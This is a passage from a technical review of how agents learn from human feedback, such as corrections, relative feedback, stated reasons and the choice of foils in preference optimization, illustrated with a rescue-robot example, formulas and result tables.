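Karalus and Lindner acknowledge that they had no human trainers and didn't measure the trainer's effort. These are serious limits, because a person can't name a better action instantly, as a simulated trainer can. If giving a score takes one second and naming an action takes four, a person could give four scores in the time it takes to name one action. In the rescue, two scores are enough to lead the robot to the detour. But each of those scores follows a mistake, and a mistake that loses ten minutes matters far more than a few seconds of the partner's time. Whether counterfactual feedback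 is worth the effort therefore depends on how serious the mistakes are, as well as how many it prevents.

### Advice before the mistake

The partner could also have told the robot in advance, "If the door is blocked, go round." Knox and Stone define this kind of advice as suggesting an action to take when a certain condition is true. Good advice can prevent even the first mistake, so it may seem better than any correction.

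A person who gives a robot a rule in advance has to foresee the situation and describe it accurately. "If the door is blocked" also covers a door blocked by a single plank, which the robot should just move. With counterfactual feedback, the robot is already in the situation, so the person only has to name the right action. The robot still has to work out where else that action applies.

When Knox and Stone compared advice with scores in 2009, many systems for taking advice required people to write it in a scripting or programming language. Language models have since made that much less of an obstacle. Their other objection to advice still applies: a trainer sometimes knows that an agent did badly without knowing exactly why, and can then give a score much more easily than advice. Such a trainer can still use Karalus and Lindner's method by leaving out the counterfactual.

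### Which way to change

So far, the robot has had three options. A robot that can move in any direction has infinitely many, and a trainer may struggle to name the best one but find it easier to say "more to the left". Researchers call this relative feedback, and *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc et al., 2025) uses it to train a model that can stand in for the trainer.

The model takes the state and the agent's proposed action, and predicts which way the trainer would move the action. The agent moves the action that way and runs the model again, until the changes become very small or it reaches a step limit. Suppose the best heading is 40° to the right, the robot proposes to go straight ahead, and each correction is about 20°. The proposed heading becomes 20° and then 40°, where a well-trained model predicts no further change.

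The rejected action is essential here because "more to the left" has no meaning without a starting point. CueLearner also learns more from each label than a method that uses only scores, because "turn clockwise" rules out a range of headings on the other side, while a −1 marks only one heading as bad.

Schiavi and colleagues used the model to guide an agent's exploration in every second episode of its early training, while the agent also learned from ordinary rewards. They tested this in simulation on a billiards table and on a four-legged robot that had to reach a goal without collisions. Programs supplied the feedback. In billiards, 500 to 1,000 labels cut training steps by about a third, and good-or-bad scores needed five times as many labels for the same gain. In the robot task, 350 to 500 labels were enough, while scores needed almost ten times as many.

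Full demonstrations, in which the trainer supplies the right action, did no better than relative feedback in billiards, but in navigation 50 to 100 of them were enough. The researchers think this is because walking straight towards the goal usually works, and an agent can learn that from a few examples.

The method also helped trained robots adapt when the necessary changes were small. When the researchers rotated the walking robot's distance sensor by 15°, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 labels brought it back to 82%. In a building with narrow corridors and doorways unlike its training environment, the robot initially succeeded 68% of the time. Corrections of up to 60° lowered that to 65%, and corrections of up to 180° lowered it to 61% and raised the collision rate from 4% to 21%. A planning program that chose the corrections itself reached 93% with the same 180° limit, so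 good corrections existed, but the model hadn't learned them.

CueLearner has some protection against a poor model. The agent explores without guidance in some episodes, the guidance eventually stops altogether, and the researchers can limit how far a correction moves an action. But they report no test with deliberately wrong labels, so it is unclear how well the method would work with a careless trainer.

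### A range of acceptable actions

People who correct a robot by hand rarely show it exactly the right movement. If a person turns the robot to 40° when 35° would have been ideal, and the robot copies the correction, it also learns the person's error. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2025) presents CLIC, a method designed to avoid this. CLIC treats a correction as evidence about a set of actions and uses the rejected action to determine the set's boundary.

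In the simplest version, the set contains every action that is closer to the correction than to what the robot did. If the robot went straight ahead (0°) and its partner corrected it to 40°, everything above 20° is acceptable. If the robot next tries 70° and the partner again corrects it to 40°, everything above 55° is excluded, which leaves the range from 20° to 55°. The ideal 35° is still in that range, and further corrections can narrow it.

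CLIC multiplies the policy's current probability for each action by a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the action fits the set, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Training moves the policy towards these new probabilities. For example, suppose the policy gives 40% of its probability to actions inside the set, where the fit is 0.9, and 60% to actions outside, where the fit is 0.1. The products are 0.36 and 0.06, so the new probability of the actions inside the set is about 86%. CLIC uses the policy's existing preferences rather than making every action in the set equally likely, because some of those actions may be poor. A variant that ignored these preferences did much worse.

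Li and colleagues compared two forms of CLIC with other methods on four simulated tasks, such as pushing an object into place and lifting something with two arms, with a program acting as the teacher. CLIC-Half builds its sets from the rule about distances and narrows them to a cone of directions. CLIC-Circular accepts only actions within a certain distance of the correction. Diffusion Policy learns to copy corrections, while PVP learns only that the correction was better than the robot's action, as in a preference comparison. The table gives success rates averaged across the tasks.

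| Method | Accurate corrections | Random errors | Direction wrong by 45° | Direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIC-Half | 95% | 91% | 88% | 93% |
| CLIC-Circular | 97% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 96% | 34% | 30% | 2% |
| PVP | 11% | 4% | 0% | 3% |

Copying the corrections works as well as CLIC if they are accurate, but fails badly if they aren't. Learning only that one action beats another hardly works, because the agent can still choose any of the countless actions that nobody has compared. This would matter much less in the rescue, which has only three actions.

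The last column covers the case where the teacher gives only a direction. The program turns "more to the right" into a small nudge, say from 0° to 5°. If the best heading is 40°, a robot that copies the nudge aims for 5°, and when it later improves to 30°, the old correction pulls it back. CLIC-Circular also fails, because its circle around 5° doesn't reach 40°. CLIC-Half still accepts everything further to the right, including 40°. So CLIC can tolerate imperfect corrections, but only if the designers know roughly what kind to expect and choose the shape of the set to match.

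CLIC has also worked with human corrections on a real robot arm. Li and colleagues had the arm push a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one. From ten difficult starting positions, it succeeded 80% of the time with CLIC, compared with 30% with Diffusion Policy trained on the same data. In another task, people used directional corrections to teach the arm to catch a ball that moved too fast for them to demonstrate a catch. By the end of training, the arm caught the ball on the first attempt 40% of the time, and always within two attempts.

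The researchers note that CLIC learns only from mistakes. A robot that is already doing fairly well gets few corrections, and CLIC ignores the steps on which the teacher gave no feedback. The researchers suggest adding positive scores for good behaviour. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (2026) applied CLIC's sets to diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random ones.

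### Corrections combined with a reward

CLIC assumes that a correction is at least roughly right, but sometimes a person recommends something completely wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with ICoPro, a method in which the agent learns from both corrections and a proxy reward, a rough formula for success that a programmer writes in advance. The rescue robot's proxy reward might subtract a point for every minute that passes.

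The agent learns a value for each action, which estimates the total reward that will follow. A person watches short clips of its behaviour and can name a better action for a moment where it went wrong. The agent then adjusts its values until the named action beats every other action by a fixed margin. The penalty for falling short is

largest value of (Q(s, a) + margin) among all actions − Q(s, named action)

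where Q is the agent's value for an action, and the margin is zero for the named action itself. With values of 0.20 for clearing, 0.10 for going round and 0.15 for waiting, and a margin of 0.1, the penalty is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. It falls to zero once going round is at least 0.1 ahead of both alternatives.

ICoPro treats the rejected action like any other alternative to the recommended one. It trains the robot to rate going round above clearing the rubble and also above waiting, which the robot never tried. ICoPro therefore infers more from the correction than Karalus and Lindner's method, which leaves the agent's prediction for waiting unchanged. This is also riskier, because the partner may never have considered waiting.

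After learning from the corrections, the agent trains on the proxy reward while continuing to apply the margin. Later rewards can weaken the effect of a bad correction, and the corrections can compensate for a misleading proxy reward. Jiang and colleagues argue that corrections and proxy rewards usually go wrong in different situations.

The researchers tested ICoPro on Atari games and simulated motorway driving, with simulated trainers that corrected at most 1% of the agent's steps. In the Atari game Boxing, the trainer scored 66. An agent that learned only from rewards scored 2, one that only copied the corrections scored 21, and ICoPro scored 62. When they replaced some corrections with random actions, ICoPro performed well as long as fewer than a quarter were random. With half of them random, it could still significantly outperform the trainer whose corrections it was using.

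### Evidence from human trainers

Jiang and colleagues also trained agents with fewer than 500 corrections from real people. On the motorway, ICoPro's car crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for an agent that only copied the same corrections. In the submarine game Seaquest, people wanted the agent to rescue divers, which the game's rewards don't properly encourage. ICoPro rescued an average of 3.2 divers per game, compared with 2.1 for the copying agent.

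In one experiment, Schiavi and colleagues gave the feedback themselves, judging whether each action was already optimal or should turn clockwise or counterclockwise. They collected 500 labels in under 40 minutes, less than five seconds each, and the robot they trained then walked through real obstacle courses with few collisions. This shows that the effort can be manageable, at least when experts choose among three options.

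These results make it plausible that people can give useful corrections, but they don't show how much an agent gains when a person names a better action as well as giving a −1. The researchers either compared ways of learning from human corrections or only checked that training worked. None of them compared people who gave only scores with people who also named better actions.

Nobody seems to have tested Karalus and Lindner's method in this way either. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023), a program proposed counterfactuals and people judged them to help adapt a robot's policy. *CREW* (2024) recruited 50 people to train agents for 30 minutes each, using a version of TAMER for continuous actions. The trainers could say only whether the agent's behaviour was good or bad. A similar study could let half the trainers also name a better action, and measure how much time all the trainers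 spent and how fast their agents learned.

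## Does it help to say why the alternative is better?

Naming a better action corrects the robot at one door, while adding a reason may also help it at others.

### What a reason adds to a choice

A preference comparison has two possible answers, so it gives the agent at most one bit of information, which is the amount needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. It gives less if the agent already considers one answer more likely. For example, if the robot assigns the detour a 73% chance of being picked, the partner's choice provides 0.84 bits on average.

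Suppose the detour is quicker than clearing the rubble, and is also better lit, quieter and under a weaker ceiling. A robot that knows nothing about rescues can't tell which of these four differences led the partner to choose the detour. If all four seem equally likely, "because it's quicker" gives the robot another two bits of information. The reason also affects what the robot does later. Suppose it reaches another blocked door the next day, where the side route is well lit but takes twenty minutes. A robot that learned to prefer lit routes will take the side route, while one that learned to prefer quick routes will clear the rubble.

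A reason is also some evidence of what didn't matter. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, treat every feature a person leaves out as irrelevant, and use this to create more training data. If the partner mentions only time, the program can swap the lighting of the two routes and assume that the partner would still choose the detour. Three unmentioned features can be swapped in seven combinations, which gives eight comparisons including the original.

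But the partner may have left out the ceiling by mistake. From the original comparison alone, the robot would tend to learn that weak ceilings are good, because the winning route had one. With the swaps, it learns instead that ceilings don't matter, which is better but still wrong.

### Turning a remark into a reward

In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), people comment on one piece of robot behaviour instead of choosing between two. A typical comment, "move farther from the stove", names a feature and a direction but doesn't explain why distance matters.

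The robot can't use such a comment until it can connect the words to its own behaviour, so Yang and colleagues train two neural networks together. One turns a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) into a list of numbers, and the other turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Each training example consists of two trajectories, A and B, and a phrase that describes how B differs from A. The phrase doesn't express a preference, so "move faster" is correct whenever B is faster, even if the user wants the robot to slow down.

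The alignment loss for each example is

loss = −log sigmoid(phrase · (B − A))

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The loss is small when the phrase points the same way as the change from A to B.

Suppose clearing the rubble is at (0.1, 0.6) and going around it is at (0.7, 0.3), so the change is (0.6, −0.3). If "be quicker" is at (1, 0), the product is 0.6 and the loss is 0.44. If "choose a safer ceiling" is at (0, 1), the product is −0.3 and the loss is higher, at 0.85, because the phrase doesn't fit the change. Another penalty keeps the numbers small, since otherwise the networks could reduce the loss just by making them bigger.

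Once the space exists, the robot can learn a particular user's reward. When the user watches it clear the rubble and says "be quicker", the program adds the phrase to the trajectory and gets (1.1, 0.6). This point represents an imagined route that is as safe as clearing the rubble but much faster, whether or not the building contains such a route.

The program then applies the Bradley-Terry formula to two kinds of preference:

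- The **explicit loss** says that the partner prefers the imagined route to the real one.
- The **implicit loss** says that the partner prefers it to the routes that other remarks would have produced. The partner could have asked for a safer ceiling but asked for speed, so speed was probably the more valuable improvement.

Suppose the robot's reward estimates are 1 for the real route, 1.5 for a quicker one and 2 for one with a safer ceiling. These estimates imply a 62% probability that the partner prefers the quicker route to the real one, so the explicit loss is only 0.47. But they imply only a 38% probability that the partner prefers the quicker route to the safer one, so the implicit loss is 0.97, and training mostly raises the value of speed relative to safety.

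This inference is risky because people don't always comment on what matters most. The partner may have mentioned speed after glancing at a clock. Yang and colleagues' simulations can't measure how often this happens, because their simulated users were more likely to mention whichever feature offered the biggest improvement, just as the implicit loss assumes.

In those simulations, a robot arm picked up a cube or pressed a button. The trained networks correctly matched new phrases to new pairs of trajectories 85% and 83% of the time, respectively. The program learned the users' rewards in fewer rounds from remarks than from comparisons, and both losses together worked better than either alone.

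Yang and colleagues also recruited ten people to train a real robot arm to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan. Each person gave twenty comparisons and twenty remarks, with half starting with comparisons and half with remarks. In questionnaires, participants scored the language method 23.9% higher on average. Each answer took them 11.3% less time with this method, even though they had to type, probably because they watched one trajectory instead of two. Nine found the language method time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons. But only six found it convenient, compared with eight for comparisons.

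The robot's behaviour seems to have improved too. Participants rated its best trajectory after every five answers, and their ratings were significantly higher overall with language (p < 0.05), although they dipped between the fifth and tenth answers. *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, a later overview by Bıyık, calls the method "almost 2×" faster than comparisons. This speedup is far larger than the time saved per answer, so most of it would have to come from needing fewer answers.

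The researchers had to prepare the robot with 321 trajectories and about 500 phrases before anyone could train it this way, and it can only interpret remarks about objects that appeared in that preparation. If none of the examples had involved ceilings, the robot could have made little use of "choose a safer ceiling." The study also replaced comparisons with remarks, so it can't show how much a reason adds to a comparison.

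### Advice with its conditions

*Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that teach other agents. A decision tree approximates the policy of the teacher, which is a trained neural network. When the teacher recommends an action, it also sends the path through the tree that led to that action, such as "the door is blocked, and there is a side corridor, so go round".

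The student adds this path to its own tree. At the next door that meets both conditions, it can go round without asking, even if the room looks different. The path is a full explanation rather than a contrastive one, since it doesn't compare going round with clearing the rubble. It is useful because it shows when the advice applies.

The teacher can give only a limited amount of advice, and the student relies on its stored advice less and less as training goes on. The student can therefore eventually do better than its teacher.

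Guo and colleagues compared advice that came with reasons to the same kind of advice without them. They tested both in Pacman, simulated football and a simulated rescue in which one agent clears rubble and another treats victims. Students who got reasons reached the teacher's level much faster in Pacman and the rescue, and slightly faster in football. They also learned faster than students who stored advice without reasons and could reuse it only in exactly the same state.

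The reasons also helped students recognise bad advice. In one experiment, the teacher had learned in a building without rubble. If the student saw rubble and the teacher's reason didn't mention it, the student ignored the advice. Students using this rule reached the best possible score within 10,000 attempts. Agents that learned from scratch, or started from a network trained in the building without rubble, did not do so consistently.

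A human partner would struggle to give reasons this complete. The path lists every condition the tree checked, while a person who says "go round because it's quicker" assumes many conditions without stating them. If a student rejected any advice that didn't mention the rubble, it might reject good advice. Guo and colleagues designed the method with human students in mind, but tested it only on programs.

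*Learning from Explanations and Demonstrations* (Tulli, Wallkötter and colleagues, 2020) reports a less encouraging result from a small experiment. Its agent learned an arithmetic board game from a teacher that explained its moves by comparing them with up to three alternatives and giving the difference in reward. Every group received the same total number of examples. The agents given explanations needed the fewest examples to win most of their games, but adding demonstrations did not help further, and the researchers concluded that the data did not confirm their hypothesis.

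This may be because the explanations gave the size of each difference but not its cause. The learner turned them into ordinary examples of moves and rewards. It stored a separate value for each move in each position, so it couldn't apply what it learned to positions it hadn't seen.

### Marking what matters

Trainers can also give a reason by pointing. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents EXPAND, a method in which the trainer judges an action as good or bad and draws boxes around the parts of the image that matter. In the rescue, the partner might mark the rubble and the entrance to the corridor.

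The program makes several copies of the image with everything outside the boxes blurred, then trains the agent on them in two ways:

- It applies the trainer's judgement to the copies as well as the original. A good action should have the highest value of all the actions, and a bad one should be at least a fixed margin below the best alternative.
- It penalises the agent if its values for the actions change when the background is blurred. The robot therefore learns that the colour of the walls shouldn't affect its choice.

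The agent also learns from the ordinary rewards of its task. Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on a simple taxi game and four Atari games, using programs as trainers. In the taxi game and Pong, it needed about 35% less experience and feedback to reach a nearly optimal policy. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, it did no better than good-or-bad judgements alone.

Blurring the whole image or cropping it at random didn't help, and sometimes made things worse. This suggests the benefit came from knowing which parts mattered, rather than from having more images. The way the agent used the boxes also mattered, since an agent trained instead to match its attention to them failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games.

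Human trainers also used EXPAND to train agents on the driving game Enduro. In up to 30 minutes, they gave an average of 2,026 judgements with boxes, about 16% fewer than the 2,405 they gave without them, but the agents trained with boxes still learned significantly better. The reduction was this small because software found the cars and lanes automatically, so trainers only had to deselect the irrelevant ones. Each method had only three training runs.

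The partner can draw a box around the rubble to show where to look, but can't use the box to say what to conclude, such as that deep rubble is a reason to go round or that clearing it takes ten minutes.

### Do reasons help beyond the labels?

Researchers can test what reasons add by training two models on the same preferences and giving the reasons to only one. Several have done this since 2024, using reasons from different sources.

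*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used simulated reasons that were always true. In its example, a person always prefers that a robot pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. These preferences don't show whether size or colour matters, so the robot may later choose a small red box over a large blue one.

Their method, ReCouPLe, also puts phrases and trajectories in a shared space. It splits each trajectory into a part that points in the same direction as the reason, and a remainder. If "be quicker" is at (1, 0), the detour at (0.7, 0.3) splits into (0.7, 0) and (0, 0.3). Training requires the first part to account for the preference. In the stricter version, the remainders of the two trajectories must also receive equal rewards, so that lighting or colour can't explain the choice.

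The researchers trained reward models on cubes where each size always had the same colour, then swapped the colours. On the task of picking up the larger cube, a model trained on labels alone chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 82% for ReCouPLe. A third model was trained to score trajectories on the same reasons, but only as an extra task, and it reached 62%. When the simulated trainer gave reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, ReCouPLe still reached 78%, so a trainer might not have to explain every choice.

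In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 350 pairs of routes taken by a simulated off-road vehicle and chose tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path" to explain their preferences. The researchers also tried a simple form of regularisation, which discourages large rewards and sudden changes in reward from one step to the next. They then trained policies on an ordinary task reward combined with the learned reward, which had a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Three people compared the resulting routes without knowing which method had produced them.

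| Reward model trained with | Success rate (0.1 / 0.2) | How often raters preferred its routes (0.1 / 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 67% / 65% | 33% / 23% |
| Labels and reasons | 73% / 68% | 65% / 67% |
| Labels and regularisation | 75% / 82% | 68% / 82% |
| All three | 78% / 73% | 67% / 80% |

Reasons clearly helped compared with labels alone, especially in the raters' judgements. But regularisation helped at least as much and required no extra work from the annotators. Adding reasons to regularisation raised the success rate at one weight and lowered it at the other. Nayak and colleagues' model predicts the tags as an extra task, much like the weak method in Hwang and colleagues' experiment. A method that made the reasons explain the preferences might have gained more from the same tags.

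The best evidence that human reasons help comes from language models. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that list their reasons before choosing the better of two answers. One group of models earned a reward for agreeing with the human choice, while the other earned it only if its reasons also matched those of human experts. The training was otherwise the same.

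The reasons raised the average score on two tests from 76.8% to 82.9% for a smaller model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a larger one. When the researchers used the larger models to train another language model, its creative-writing score was 69% with reasons and 62% without. On difficult general prompts, the difference was two points, within the margin of error.

Training on labels alone also made the models' reasons worse. The share of reasons with praise for one answer but no comparison to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward included human reasons, that share fell to almost zero. But labels were still needed, because models rewarded only for their reasons gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the quality of a reward model's reasons helps predict how well later training goes, beyond what its accuracy on labels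 predicts.

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, asked language models to write reasons for existing preferences. A model trained with these reasons needed about 3,000 comparisons to beat its starting version 60% of the time, while one trained on labels alone needed 9,000. Such reasons can't show what the person who made the choice was thinking, so the gain must come from knowledge already in the model that wrote them.

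The researchers also derive a limit on how much worse a model can do on new comparisons than on its training data. Adding reasons tightens this limit if the choice largely predicts the reason. That condition suits general reasons such as "it's clearer", and the researchers' model did learn faster from general reasons than from detailed ones. It doesn't suit the rescue, because the choice alone doesn't show that time mattered rather than lighting, which is the useful part of the reason.

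### When the reason is wrong

Bad reasons can make the trained model much worse. When Just et al. shuffled the reasons so that they no longer matched the answers, the resulting model lost 99% of its comparisons with a model trained on the original reasons. A model trained on reasons that were the opposite of the truth lost 87%.

People's mistakes are usually less extreme, but they can be hard to detect. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI-written answers and justify their choices. Four times per person, the next page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many went on to justify a choice they hadn't made. One participant praised the rejected answer for being "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

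The justification page showed only one answer, which made the swap harder to notice. A trainer who has to explain why one option is better would normally see both. Even so, Wu's results suggest that people may come up with their stated reason after choosing, rather than choose because of it.

How much it matters whether a stated reason was the real one depends on what the agent is supposed to learn. Suppose a rescue robot's partner chose the side corridor out of habit, and thought of saying it was quicker only when asked for a reason. If the corridor really is quicker, the robot still learns something true about rescues. But if the robot is trying to learn what its partner wants, it will wrongly conclude that the partner cares about speed.

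## Which alternative should an action be compared with?

Spending ten minutes clearing the rubble is a good choice for the rescue robot if the alternative is to wait five minutes and then clear it, but a bad one if the alternative is the two-minute detour. A trainer who compares two actions has to choose this alternative, called the foil. A trainer who only gives scores usually has a foil in mind too, but doesn't state it.

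### Too many differences, or too small a gap

If a preference comes without a reason, the robot can't tell which of several differences between the two behaviours led to it. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that the two behaviours should therefore differ as little as possible, except in what makes one better.

If the two behaviours are about equally good, though, people struggle to choose. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked people to compare clips of simulated robots whose true rewards the researchers knew. People skipped more pairs and answered less accurately as the gap in reward shrank.

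Mu and colleagues' method learns which clips people can tell apart, then shows people more pairs of that kind. The researchers tested it on a simulated walking robot, with 100 human answers in each run. People could choose between the clips in 63% of the method's pairs, compared with 53% for an older selection method. Their choices matched the true rewards 87% of the time, compared with 67% for the older method. The robot also learned to walk better, scoring 421 points instead of 266, although each method had only three runs. Selecting only the clearest pairs worked badly in other tasks, probably because those pairs were too similar to one another.

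A useful pair therefore has a large gap in quality and few irrelevant differences. An example would be two runs through the same building that differ only at the blocked door.

### Direct preference optimization

Much of the recent evidence about foils comes from language models, where the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. Researchers often train these models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. DPO adjusts the policy directly, without the separate reward that Christiano and colleagues' method learns.

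It scores each answer by how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

r(answer) = β × log(current probability / original probability)

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with r as the reward. The constant β is often between 0.03 and 0.1, but setting it to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. The table shows a robot before training and two versions it could become after training. The partner prefers going round over clearing.

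| | Go round | Clear | Wait | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.69 |
| Robot A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.29 |
| Robot B | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.29 |

Robot A has doubled the probability of the detour, while robot B has halved it. Both have the same loss because the probability of the detour relative to clearing has tripled in each case. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the general point that training can minimise the loss just by making the rejected answer less likely, without making the preferred one more likely. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, the preferred answer is especially likely to lose probability when the two answers are nearly the same. A very close foil can therefore make the preferred action less likely, at least with plain DPO.

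### Revising the agent's own answer

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues make close pairs using a method called CLAIR. The model being trained writes an answer, and a stronger model revises it, changing as little as possible. The original becomes the rejected answer and the revision the preferred one. In one example, the model wrote that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris, and the revision corrected this to three. But the revision also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, so even a careful revision can contain differences unrelated to the mistake.

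The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with GPT-4-turbo as the reviser. They built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts:

- **CLAIR**: Llama's answer against GPT-4-turbo's revision of it.
- **On-policy judge**: two answers by Llama, with GPT-4-turbo choosing the better one.
- **Off-policy judge**: two answers by other models, with a preference already recorded.
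- **Stronger preferred**: Llama's answer against a fresh one that GPT-4-turbo wrote without seeing Llama's.

The last dataset is a control. Its preferred answers come from the stronger model, as they do in CLAIR, so a difference in results between the two is unlikely to be due only to which model wrote those answers.

The researchers measured similarity in two ways. One was the share of tokens (words or parts of words) in either answer that appeared in both. The other was the number of single-character edits needed to turn one answer into the other. They also tried a different loss, APO-zero, which explicitly raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one:

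APO-zero loss = −sigmoid(r(preferred)) + sigmoid(r(rejected))

For the two robots above, this gives −0.27 for robot A and −0.19 for robot B, so training favours the robot that goes round more often. The last two columns of the next table show the change in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

| Dataset | Tokens shared | Edits | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
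| CLAIR | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| On-policy judge | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Off-policy judge | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| Stronger preferred | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 |

CLAIR did much better than the control with either loss. Better writing in the preferred answers probably doesn't explain this, because when the researchers trained Llama only to copy those answers, the fresh ones helped more than the revisions (2.45 points against 0.65). The revisions helped more only when the model also learned from the answers they replaced.

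The case for CLAIR over on-policy judged pairs is weaker. With DPO, CLAIR produced a much smaller gain than the on-policy pairs, whose answers were nearly as similar to each other as those in CLAIR's pairs. The 7.65-point gain also comes from the best of 18 versions saved during training, and the average gain was 2.93. On a second version of MixEval-Hard, the best gain was 5.95 points with CLAIR and 5.35 with the on-policy pairs. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, the on-policy pairs produced a gain of 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for CLAIR.

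### How much the rejected answer matters

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the preferred answer matters most. They collected answers of varying quality to each prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained a Llama-3.1 model on different pairings. When they raised the quality of the preferred answers and kept the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers about the same, AlpacaEval scores rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points. When they kept the same preferred answers and chose worse rejected ones, scores rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

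They also derived the policy that minimises the DPO loss, assuming that the preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently:

new probability ∝ original probability × (frequency among preferred / frequency among rejected)^(1/β)

If the rejected answers come from the original model and β is 1, the original model's probability cancels out, and the trained model just reproduces the preferred answers. In a related experiment, the model kept supplying new rejected answers during training while the preferred ones stayed fixed. It scored 37.6 on one set of prompts and 19.0 on another, compared with 35.8 and 18.7 for a model that only copied the preferred answers.

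This is consistent with the CLAIR result, because Pan and colleagues varied how good the rejected answer was, while the CLAIR control varied how similar it was. For the partner, recommending a good route matters more than finding a terrible one to compare it with. Once the partner has a good route, comparing it with one that is otherwise similar may still make the lesson clearer.

### Failures that nearly succeed

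An agent's own failures are often poor foils. *Co-Evolving Agents* (Jung, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to buy a machine-washable curtain of a certain size for under $60. It clicked on an early search result, picked the right size and bought it without checking anything else. This attempt differs from an expert's purchase in many ways at once.

Jung and colleagues therefore train a second agent to produce failures that come closer to success. It learns only from pairs of failures, always preferring the one with the higher score. On the curtain task, it checked size, washability and price, and still failed, but it scored 0.75 instead of 0.50. The main agent then learns from comparisons between expert behaviour and both agents' failures, and between failures of different quality.

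With Llama-2-7B, the average score rose from 63.0 to 66.7 on a shopping test and from 55.5 to 62.0 on unfamiliar science tasks, compared with a method that used only the main agent's failures. When the researchers replaced the second agent with another one trained to succeed, the shopping score was 62.8, so an extra agent wasn't enough by itself to improve the score.

Closeness to success is a less certain cause of the gain. Only 25% of the second agent's shopping attempts were failures that scored above 0.6, compared with 23% for the older method. The second agent's failures were also more varied, and the main agent received comparisons between failures, which the older method lacked.

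People might find such near misses hard to judge, as Mu and colleagues' labellers did with similar clips. Here the labels stayed reliable because a program scored every attempt from 0 to 1. How close a foil should be to the action therefore depends partly on how small a difference the person or program giving the feedback can detect.

### Judging an agent by its habits

A trainer who gives a score doesn't have to name a foil, but the score may still depend on one. TAMER assumes that the same action in the same situation deserves the same score, whatever the agent usually does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares.

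For two rounds, the dog crossed the green squares, took a safe but long route, or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round, the dog took the long route in every group. People rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

| What the dog did before | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | 9.8 |
| Took the safe but long route | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

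People tended to reward the step if it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. The first group differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the advantage, which compares an action with the agent's current policy. If the robot usually waits five minutes before clearing the rubble, clearing it immediately has an advantage of five minutes. Once the robot has learned to go round, clearing has an advantage of minus eight minutes. Going round has an advantage of eight minutes if the robot always clears immediately, four if it clears immediately half the time and goes round otherwise, and none if it always goes round. This would explain why people stop praising good behaviour once it becomes routine, a pattern *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019)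 also describes.

Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage:

change in parameters = step size × feedback × gradient of log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of action *a* in state *s*, and the gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely. Praise raises the action's probability, criticism lowers it, and no feedback leaves it unchanged.

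TAMER can switch to a wrong action when the trainer gives less praise for the right one. Suppose it predicts a score of 4 for the right action and 3 for a wrong one. If the trainer now gives the right action only +1, a step size of 0.5 lowers its predicted score to 2.5, and the agent chooses the wrong action. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a real robot. They used many rapid rewards to train it to stay still near a ball, but after one more small reward for staying, it drove forward. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER failed on the two that combined simpler skills. One of the researchers did all the training, so these results are weak evidence of how well ordinary users would do.

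### Judging against the best decision

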